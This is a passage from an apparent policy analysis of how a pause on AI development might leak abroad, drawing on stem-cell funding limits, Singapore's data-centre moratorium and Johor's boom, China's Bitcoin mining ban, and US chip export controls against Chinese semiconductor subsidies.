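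The rivals most interested in the field were also small. Singapore could recruit about fifty senior scientists, but it could not easily keep them, since researchers who move for a better laboratory may move again when another is built elsewhere. Loo reports in *Singapore biotech drive loses star Dolly-creator scientist* that Colman and the Lanes were leaving after the government had spent more than $2.1 billion on biomedicine in five years. The World Bank had warned that Singapore relied too heavily on "footloose" scientists.

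From 2007 scientists could turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones, without using an embryo. Löser and colleagues found that Americans published 67 percent of the research on these cells in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011, still far more than their share of research on embryonic stem cells, the field Bush had limited. Sweden, Singapore, Israel and South Korea, which had all specialised in embryonic stem cells, had played no major part in the new field by the end of 2011.

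A legal ban would probably have set US research back much more than the funding limit did, because donors can replace a missing grant but a ban applies no matter who funds the work. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries that restricted the research itself, typically by law, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. These countries produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells and 25 percent of those on RNA interference, but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Some may have been less interested in the field to begin with, but the gap is much larger than any the US funding limit produced over the same period.

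The stem-cell case is only a partial guide to an AI pause. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so withholding federal research grants would barely slow it. An effective pause would have to bind those companies, which would cut off the kind of private money that helped American stem-cell research recover. A rival country would then have a better chance of overtaking the US than Britain or Singapore had in 2001.

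## Singapore's data-centre moratorium and the boom in Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres, the buildings full of servers that run websites, cloud services and AI models. Johor, the Malaysian state across the border, had hardly any at the time. By November 2026 it had 19 operating, and developers were planning about five times as much capacity there as Singapore has. The pause applied to buildings rather than research, and private companies accounted for most of the shift to Johor.

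### Why Singapore stopped, and how it reopened

Singapore, a small island, was adding data centres quickly. The government approved 14 on state-owned industrial land in five years, according to the trade ministry's answer to a question in Parliament (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, 2021). Their computers could draw a total of 768 megawatts of electricity, compared with 307 megawatts for the 12 approved in the previous five years. DatacenterDynamics (2022) reports that data centres used about 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020. Even an ambitious plan to cover roofs and reservoirs with solar panels would meet only 4 percent of the country's electricity demand by 2030.

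The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted new ones on existing state land. It told the industry in 2019 but confirmed the moratorium publicly only at the end of 2020. Companies could still build centres that were already authorised, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Singapore's capacity therefore kept growing during the pause.

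In January 2022 Singapore's trade ministry (MTI) said it had finished its review and would be "more selective" in future. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) puts total data-centre capacity at about 1,000 megawatts. A pilot scheme then offered 60 megawatts to centres with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or less. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At 1.3, a centre uses 30 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every 100 its computers use.

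The government received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, according to *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). A larger plan followed in May 2024. It would add at least 300 megawatts to the existing 1,400, and another 200 for operators that use green energy (EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*). The next round lowered the PUE limit to 1.25 and required at least half of the power to come from green sources (EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre*, 2025). Four operators won 50 megawatts each in August 2026 (The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*).

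The two rounds released about 280 megawatts in the seven years after the pause began, compared with 768 in the five years that worried the government. Companies could apply to build again from 2022, but the rounds had room for very few of them.

### What Malaysia offered

Johor had cheap land, electricity and water, and was close enough to serve customers in Singapore. The first phase of a 130-megawatt centre owned by Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore company, was running within a year, according to CNA's *Cheaper energy and water, abundant land make Johor a magnet*. One of the company's managing directors called the support from federal and state officials "phenomenal".

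Malaysia's 2022 budget added tax relief for data centres and undersea cables. *Guidelines and Procedures for the Application of Digital Ecosystem Acceleration (DESAC) Scheme* (2024), from the national investment agency MIDA, lets new companies either pay a special income tax rate of 10 or 15 percent for five or ten years, or deduct 60 or 100 percent of their capital spending, excluding land, from taxable income. A company that gets the full deduction and spends 1 billion ringgit (about $245 million) on buildings and equipment can earn its next billion ringgit tax-free. At least half of its staff must be Malaysians earning 5,000 ringgit or more a month, and the better terms also require using local suppliers and working with universities.

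In August 2023 Malaysia's national electricity company, TNB, announced a "Green Lane" that would cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12 (TNB, 2023).

It is hard to say how much of this was opportunistic investment. The tax guidelines are about Malaysia's digital economy and do not mention Singapore. But in its *Guidelines for Sustainable Development of Data Centre*, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) aims to make the country Southeast Asia's data-centre hub, a position Singapore already held.

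Some companies moved before the help was available, so the formal schemes seem to have enlarged a movement that had already begun. Bridge Data Centres, based in Singapore, had planned to expand there in 2019 but turned to Malaysia because of the moratorium. It announced a 100-megawatt campus in Johor in late 2021, shortly before applications for the tax relief opened, although it may have known the relief was coming. The operator GDS signed a power agreement in October 2022 for supply nine months later, in July 2023 (MIDA's *TNB to start supplying high voltage electricity* (2023)). The Green Lane did not yet exist when GDS signed.

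Singapore has also helped Johor grow. Singapore and Malaysia are developing a joint special economic zone, where some companies will pay 5 percent corporate tax for 15 years, according to DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025). This suggests that Johor is partly an outlet for an industry that Singapore has no room for, rather than purely a rival.

### Planned capacity and running capacity

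Headlines about Johor's boom mix centres that are running with centres that may never exist.

| Date | Megawatts in Johor | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 | Capacity before the boom |
| January 2025 | 397 | Running |
| January 2025 | 3,782 | Running, under construction, committed and early-stage |
| Mid-2025 | 5,800 | All stages, including 2,000 in new announcements |
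| July 2026 | 7,000 | Planned total |

The figure for 2021 is from W.Media's *Johor*, and the figures for January 2025 are from DC Byte. The mid-2025 total is from Knight Frank, a property consultancy, as reported in The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* (2025). The last figure is an estimate by JLL, another property consultancy, from a Reuters article that Khaleej Times published as *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

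In DC Byte's count, 61 percent of the total was early-stage, meaning that developers still lacked something essential. Johor had passed Singapore across all stages, with 3,782 megawatts to 1,517, but Singapore still had more capacity running, with 1,072 megawatts to Johor's 397. JLL describes 7,000 megawatts as an eightfold increase, which implies that Johor had about 875 megawatts running in mid-2026, still well below the 1,400 that Singapore reports.

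Reuters calls Johor the "$35 billion beneficiary" of Singapore's moratorium. By November 2025, Johor had approved 51 projects worth 183 billion ringgit, or about $45 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*. Only 17 were operating. Approved investment is what companies say they will spend, often over many years.

Part of the gap between approved and used power exists because operators open large centres in phases and reserve electricity for the later phases. But some operators reserve power they may never need. Gupta (2026) reports in *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite* that the rating agency S&P found Malaysian regulators now use higher tariffs and minimum-use rules to discourage this.

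### The moratorium or the AI boom?

The moratorium began more than three years before demand for AI surged, so their effects on Johor can be roughly separated. In early 2021, about two years into the pause, Johor still had only 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity. EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped* dates the start of Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, when Singapore had formally reopened and ChatGPT had just appeared. The moratorium could still have contributed despite this delay, because data centres take time to plan and build and Singapore was still finishing the ones it had authorised. But by the time Johor grew quickly, demand for AI was also a cause.

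Singapore's past approvals suggest how much construction the pause displaced. At 768 megawatts every five years, the government would have approved about 460 megawatts in three years. If approvals had kept growing as fast as before, by 2.5 times every five years, it would have approved about 1,150. Johor had 397 megawatts running in January 2025, less than either estimate, so the moratorium could account for nearly all of that capacity.

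Singapore's moratorium could not account for 7,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor. Singapore would never have housed that much, because at the 2020 rate of use it would have taken about half of the country's electricity. Demand was also rising far beyond Johor. Knight Frank counted almost 13,000 megawatts of new projects across the Asia-Pacific region in the first half of 2025, 160 percent more than a year earlier.

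Reuters probably overstates the moratorium's effect by linking it to the whole $35 billion of investment in Johor. The South China Morning Post reports that Malaysia approved $26.6 billion of data-centre investment from 2021 to 2023, and that at least a quarter went to Johor. If Johor's share was close to that minimum, or about $7 billion, most of its investment came later, during the AI boom.

The two causes also worked together. The moratorium probably determined where many of the first centres were built, and by the time AI companies needed far more space, Johor had experienced operators and a utility that could connect new centres quickly.

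### Energy and water limits

Singapore and Johor have similar climates, so their limits are easy to compare. Water use is measured in cubic metres per megawatt-hour of electricity that the computers consume.

| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of new centres | 1.3 or lower in the 2022 pilot, 1.25 from December 2025 | 1.4 for large single-company centres, 1.6 or 1.7 for others |
| Water use | 2.0 or lower, as a ten-year target | 2.2 nationally, 1.8 in Johor |
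| Force | Condition of winning capacity | Condition of tax relief; in Johor, the water limit is also a condition of approval |

For the same computing, a large centre that just meets Malaysia's energy limit uses 12 percent more electricity than one that just meets Singapore's. On paper, Johor's water limit of 1.8 is at least as strict as Singapore's. A state official quoted in Malay Mail's *How Johor vets data centres* (2026) said the two limits were the same, while Structure Research's *Singapore government to release another 300MW of data centre capacity* gives Singapore's target as 2.0. (Gupta's article gives 1.8 as Johor's energy limit and 1.4 as its water limit, but the two figures appear to be swapped.) Singapore's data centres use mostly reclaimed water, according to MSE's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Data Centres' Use of Fresh Water* (2026). Johor has told some developers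 to use treated sewage, but its operating centres also use river water treated for the public supply.

Singapore is about to write stricter rules into law. *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a 2026 bill that would require a licence for every data centre of 3 megawatts or more and set sustainability duties, with fines of up to 10 percent of an operator's turnover in Singapore. Malaysia's national limits apply only to companies that want the tax relief.

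### How Johor tightened its rules

In April 2024 Johor set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies to check each project's water, power and cooling before the developer could apply for planning permission. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output* reports that the 19 centres now operating had asked for 73 million litres of water a day and that the state, under this process, approved 21 million, about 1 percent of the treated water it produces.

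In November 2025 Johor stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" centres, which have simpler infrastructure. Officials said that such a centre could use 50 million litres of water a day, up to 200 times as much as one in a higher tier. The ban probably had little effect on the industry. Fifty million litres is more than twice the amount Johor has approved for all 19 operating centres together, so none of them can be using close to that much. The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments* also notes that the largest centres are typically Tier 3 or higher.

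Johor also rejected up to 30 percent of new applications in 2025, according to an industry report covered in The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. The report cites mismatched utility schedules, confusion over who should build substations, and planning problems that developers noticed late. These problems suggest a strained grid more than high environmental standards.

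Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia's federal government had been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years, but he did not define an AI data centre. In CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, a planning consultant warns that every operator will claim to run one if the definition is loose.

That month residents of Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre. The Chinese company ZDATA was building a 300-megawatt complex there, and the construction site was 150 metres from one retired man's back door. Neighbours complained of dust, weak water pressure and the loss of green hills. ZDATA denied causing the water problems, and the land developer set up free car washes. A local member of the state assembly conceded that data centres should not be so close to homes.

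Electricity prices may also change. Data centres could take about 31 percent of Malaysia's supply by 2035, and the government is studying a "user-pays" tariff to protect households, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026).

### Laxity or late learning?

Johor let the industry grow for about three years before it vetted projects systematically, partly because of inexperience. Singapore had been no quicker to act. Singapore approved more than 1,000 megawatts over ten years before it called a halt, while Johor had fewer than 400 megawatts running when it created its committee. Johor's problem was that it had by then attracted plans for several times that much.

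Malaysia chose looser energy limits than Singapore while it was trying to attract investors. Inexperience cannot explain this, because Singapore's figure of 1.3 was public from early 2022 and Malaysia could have copied it. Looser limits may be reasonable for a country with more land and power to spare, but they undermine one aim of Singapore's pause, which was to meet its climate commitments. Moving a data centre to Malaysia does nothing for the climate. Malaysia's own guidelines put the emissions of Peninsular Malaysia's grid at 0.76 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 2021.

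Johor does seem to have learned, belatedly, to restrict data centres' water use. Its limit is now at least as strict as Singapore's, and it grants operators less than a third of the water they request. It learned because the harm fell on voters who could see it. Residents notice dust and dry taps within weeks, when a government can still refuse the next project. A country that overtook another in frontier AI might not get such an early and tolerable warning.

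### On to Thailand?

Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters in July 2026 that tighter scrutiny in Malaysia might send investment elsewhere, and that he was already seeing more enquiries about Thailand. He also said that Johor remained among the most stable places to build. Malaysia's rules are unlikely to be the main reason for investors' interest in Thailand, given the timing. Thailand approved 26 data-centre projects worth 499 billion baht (about $15 billion) in 2025, according to The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows*, and Johor banned designs that use a lot of water only in November of that year.

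Investors who went to Thailand to avoid controls soon faced them there too. In September 2026 the Thai government suspended construction of 49 data centres while it wrote new standards (The Straits Times' *Thailand freezes 49 data centres as resource fears escalate*). The rules it agreed in November limit noise and heat, require operators to recirculate cooling water, and confine centres above 20 megawatts to industrial zones.

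Thailand also found that many applications were speculative. More than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 megawatts, but the finance minister said only about a quarter or fewer had genuine plans, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centres*. Large investors must now provide a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht for each megawatt they reserve. They get half of it back when they use 50 percent of their proposed capacity, and the rest at 70 percent.

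Thailand intervened when only 17 of its 57 approved data centres were operating. If governments in the region are learning from one another's booms, a company that moves to avoid strict rules will gain less time with each move.

### What Singapore lost and kept

Singapore lost most of the region's new construction, and its remaining space became expensive. Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application* puts Singapore's vacancy rate below 2 percent. Chow, Lai and Liu (2023) interviewed 31 people in the industry for *Interim Report* and heard that the moratorium had significantly raised costs for operators and their customers. The job loss was probably small, because all of Singapore's data centres directly employed only about 7,000 people.

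Singapore kept the work that has to be near its banks and undersea cables. Chow and colleagues expected sensitive data, financial trading and AI to stay, while storage, video streaming and social media moved to cheaper places, but much of the AI work has since gone to Johor. W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* ranks Singapore as the region's main network hub and the first choice for work that cannot tolerate delays. More than 20 applicants competed in each of Singapore's two application rounds, so the government could require efficient designs and wider investment from those it selected.

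Singaporean companies also own part of the industry that moved to Johor. Keppel built Johor's first data centre, and Singtel is developing a campus there with Telekom Malaysia that could reach 200 megawatts. Singapore still benefits from some of the activity that left, as the United States did through its stem-cell scientists' work with foreign partners.

The pause produced less new technology than its supporters might have hoped. When a member of Parliament asked in 2024 what breakthroughs had come out of it, the communications ministry's reply, MCI (2024), listed a new standard for running tropical data centres at higher temperatures and the promises of the companies that had won capacity, but no specific invention.

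### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Computing can move much faster when the machines already exist. Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete to process transactions and earn new coins. In June 2021 China, which then had more Bitcoin mining than any other country, banned it. The computing power used for mining worldwide fell by 38 percent that month but had almost fully recovered by December, largely in other countries.

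*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) tracks the change with data that mining groups gave to the University of Cambridge. Between the end of April and the end of August, China's reported share of the world total fell to zero, while the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent.

Some of this would have happened without the ban. China's share of bitcoin mining had already dropped from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, while the American share quadrupled (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). Shares can also mislead when the total is shrinking, but the absolute figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) still show a clear effect. American mining power grew about four times as fast from June to August as it had from January to June.

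Mining in China fell by less than reported. The country's reported share jumped back to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, and the Cambridge researchers think that many in China had probably never stopped. Reported figures can therefore overstate both how completely a ban stopped an activity and how much of that activity moved abroad.

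Kazakhstan soon regretted some of its growth in mining. Repeated power cuts in late 2021 forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on them and pursued those who had not registered. By January 2022, the country's share of global mining had fallen to 13.2 percent, partly because other countries were growing. Its own mining power was only 9 percent below its October peak.

Subsidies can explain little of this shift, because the American share jumped within two months and few governments could design and pay out a new subsidy that quickly. The Cambridge researchers suggest that miners went to particular American states for cheap electricity, spare room in existing facilities and favourable laws. Those laws may have included tax breaks, but the bill the researchers cite from Georgia, the leading state, dates from February 2022, when Georgia already had almost a third of American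 mining.

Miners could ship their machines and plug them in wherever there was power, but companies leaving Singapore had to wait for new buildings. AI chips fall in between, since they are easy to transport but need elaborate cooling and fast networks. If a country paused AI by closing data centres but let the owners keep their chips, the speed of leakage would depend on how much suitable space was vacant abroad.

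## US chip export controls and China's semiconductor subsidies

American controls on chip sales to China are a form of export denial rather than a pause in development. Since 2018 the United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, while its own companies have kept developing chips and AI as fast as they can. China therefore lost access to inputs that it would have kept under a pause. The case is still useful because it shows how much the Chinese government will spend on a technology that AI depends on, and how soon that spending produces results.

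### From blacklisting Huawei to restricting rented chips

The early controls targeted particular companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration put Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures chips, on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply listed companies. In May 2020 the administration extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to withhold extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them.

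In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to all of China. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. Its A800, for example, exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the restricted A100. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the rules, restricted those versions too, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

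In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, to its export controls. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China, and in August it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse sales of the much stronger H200, but since January 2026 it has considered them case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). China can receive at most half as many of these chips as American customers do. The chips must also pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff (Gibson Dunn, *The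 Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements*, 2026). But in April 2026 the government moved to stop sales of American tools to parts of Hua Hong, another Chinese chip manufacturer, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts the remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them abroad, including in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for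 American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule could therefore slow the data-centre boom in Johor, Malaysia.

### What China had planned, and what it added

China's chip policy predates the US export controls. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Its "Made in China 2025" plan called for domestic factories to meet 40 percent of China's demand for chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to Caixin (2020), a Chinese business publication.

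The best-known source of government money for China's chip industry is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies. Fortune (2024) gives the size of the fund's three phases.

| Phase | Year | Yuan | Dollars | American controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion | $19.5 billion | Before the current campaign |
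| II | 2019 | 204.1 billion | $28.7 billion | Huawei on the Entity List |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion | $47.5 billion | Advanced chips and equipment restricted for all of China |

Local governments' own funds had budgets of around 333 billion yuan in 2017, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. Together with the first phase of the Big Fund, that comes to about $70 billion at the exchange rates METI used. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates total public funding since 2014 at $150 billion. If local governments spent what they had budgeted, nearly half of that total was planned before the controls began in 2018.

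The Big Fund's earlier phases help to estimate how much the export controls added to its third. The fund has raised money every five years, so a third phase was due in 2024 even without the 2022 US controls. The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first. At that growth rate, the third would have reached 300 billion yuan. It reached 344 billion, which is only 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) above the trend.

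But American pressure may already have enlarged the fund's second phase, which began five months after Huawei went on the Entity List. If both later phases would otherwise have been the size of the first, the controls added 271 billion yuan (about $37 billion), half of what the two phases raised. The true figure for the fund probably lies between this estimate and the previous one, but neither includes local money, cheap loans or tax relief.

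The tax relief looks more like a direct response. In August 2020, three months after the United States restricted what foreign factories could make for Huawei, China's State Council announced a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax for makers of relatively advanced chips. EY's *China Tax & Investment Express* (2020) finds no equivalent to the exemption in earlier tax rules. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European organisations, linked the government's concern about foreign chips to the Huawei restrictions.

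Other countries were also raising their support. The OECD finds that chip subsidies have grown relative to revenue since at least 2020 and that support has increased in most of the regions it covers. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised about $52.7 billion. China might therefore have increased its spending even without export controls.

CSIS reports that the Chinese government also ordered telecom operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and that it now discourages purchases of American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary." In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for extraordinary measures to achieve chip breakthroughs during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Zhejiang province has set a five-year target of designing and making chips at the 7- to 3-nanometre level, which would take it close to the current frontier.

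### What Chinese factories can make in 2026

SMIC makes Huawei's newest AI chips with a 7-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI puts the process's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and makes errors more likely.

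Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with equivalent processes. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Huawei processors, while TSMC takes about three months with similar processes. Huawei has shrunk the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, the share of chips that work, because a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect.

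Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 that year. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped by Huawei alone, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

Foreign silicon may explain part of the difference. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's best chip in 2025 used two pieces, so this supply could have covered the whole year's output. Shipments in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how much SMIC could make.

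Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. About a third of them depend on foreign memory, either smuggled or from the stockpile. Half use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Without foreign memory, Huawei would make just under a million chips, which is consistent with Forkast's report that it might struggle to reach that number. Manufacturing capacity limits production less than memory does. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of pieces of AI silicon a year if it made nothing else.

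Chinese memory production is growing fast. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, show the leading firm, CXMT, increasing its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. As of September 2025, the United States had not put CXMT on the Entity List, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the firm could still buy American equipment. Some of this growth is therefore happening where US export controls are incomplete.

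China now meets much more of its own demand than it used to.

| Chinese suppliers' share of | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All chips used in China | About 15% in 2020 | About 30% |
| Chipmaking equipment bought in China | 10–15% before the controls | 35% |
| AI chips sold in China | 5% or less before the controls | 41–58% |

The figures for all chips come from Caixin and CSIS, and those for equipment from CSIS. Nvidia has said it once had 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market, which leaves at most 5 percent for everyone else. IDC puts Chinese suppliers' share of the market at 41 percent in 2025. The 58 percent is the sum of Chinese companies' shares by value, as estimated by the brokerage Bernstein and reported in *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Forecasts for later years range from 50 percent, in CSIS's account,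 to 90 percent, in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Chinese suppliers can hold a large share of the market while buyers still get fewer chips than they want. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says the company's AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that it lacks the capacity to meet demand even there (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*). If imports stopped and Chinese suppliers sold the same number of chips, their share would rise to 100 percent, but the country would have fewer chips.

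About two thirds of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers bought in 2025 was still foreign. Direct American equipment sales to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, though these figures exclude American sales through third countries. Chinese firms supply 40 percent of their home market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment, but lithography is harder for them. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, but Epoch AI expects China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

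### Waste and fraud

The Big Fund's first phase had a "scattergun" approach that critics later blamed for waste and fraud, according to eeNews Europe. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and around the same time it investigated several other people connected with the fund. The government set up the third phase two years later, with the finance ministry as the largest shareholder. Pan wrote in the South China Morning Post that it did so despite a record of corruption in such programmes.

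Local governments also backed projects that produced nothing. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced chip factories, nearly as much as the first phase of the Big Fund. It ran short of money and dismissed its staff in 2021 before making any chips for sale.

These cases are poor evidence that the controls caused waste by making China rush, because Hongxin began before the controls and the investigation of the fund's managers came before the October 2022 rules. They do show how badly a government can spend when it invests heavily in a field where few officials can tell a sound project from a hopeless one. A government rushing to exploit a rival's pause would face the same problem with less time to evaluate projects.

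The rush since 2022 has had more visible engineering drawbacks. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to push its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them in one system, which draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. An ordinary company would not work this way if it could buy better parts, but a government that wants independence may think that goal justifies the drawbacks.

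Economists disagree about whether the subsidies have made Chinese firms more efficient. The OECD (2026) finds that subsidies help recipients in heavily supported industries, including semiconductors, gain global market share. The OECD also argues that the money has not raised productivity or profits, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, which presents a rebuttal by Chinese researchers. The researchers reject the idea that subsidies rather than efficiency drove the firms' expansion.

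### Did the controls build a competitor?

Critics think the controls gave Chinese suppliers willing customers, which subsidies had failed to do. CSIS points out that the Chinese government had urged companies for decades to use Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were generally better. Even after large subsidies began in 2014, Chinese equipment makers' share of their home market stayed low until 2021. Then the controls made foreign supplies unreliable, and buyers who feared losing access turned to domestic firms.

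Customers also help a supplier improve. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and software in 2026, and Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with it before the release. Epoch AI thinks this could become a cycle in which AI companies find faults, Huawei fixes them, and the better chips attract more users. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said American policy has "already largely backfired." Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business, so Huang has an interest in making this argument.

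The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls harm the countries imposing them as well. It says that disruption has cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they could have spent on research, and that China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also argues that the controls have made cooperation on AI safety harder.

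Supporters of the controls focus on what China can make rather than who buys it. McGuire calculates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. DeepSeek's experience also supports their case. When it tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

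McGuire's argument also holds despite a forecast that proved too low. McGuire included a generous scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and by IDC's count Huawei shipped slightly more than that. Even in that scenario, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so doubling the number of chips made little difference.

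In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the important question is where the United States would be in the competition without the controls. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and so benefits if they are short of chips. Chhabra also quoted Xi Jinping's admission in April 2025 that China lacked some "key core technologies".

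Both sides can be right about the present, since a company can dominate its home market with chips that are years behind the leading ones. They disagree about whether sales in a protected home market will eventually let Chinese firms catch up.

One piece of evidence will be Huawei's output after its stockpile of foreign memory runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026. If Huawei makes as many powerful chips in 2027 with Chinese memory, the critics' case will be much stronger. If output falls, the progress of 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on what Chinese firms had bought or smuggled.

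China also advanced quickly in products that the United States did not restrict. Its capacity for older, simpler chips grew four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world's total. The controls did not cover most of these chips, so China could build a large industry without being cut off from foreign supply. The comparison with restricted products is imperfect because Chinese companies also bought domestic versions of unrestricted chips in case the controls spread.

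The pattern in chipmaking equipment resembles the IMF's finding that subsidies help most where a country is already competitive. Demand rose for all types of Chinese tools, but Chinese firms gained most in etching and deposition and have not yet sold an EUV machine. A guaranteed customer seems to help a firm with a usable product far more than one without.

The American decision to allow H200 sales could have shown how Chinese companies would choose between Huawei and Nvidia if they were free to buy from either. Chinese companies placed orders, but Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, and none had shipped by spring 2026. Small deliveries began later and accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huawei's protected market therefore now depends on Chinese as well as American policy. The H200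 episode doesn't show whether Beijing would have closed the market without the earlier controls, which is the central question in the dispute.

### What carries over to a pause

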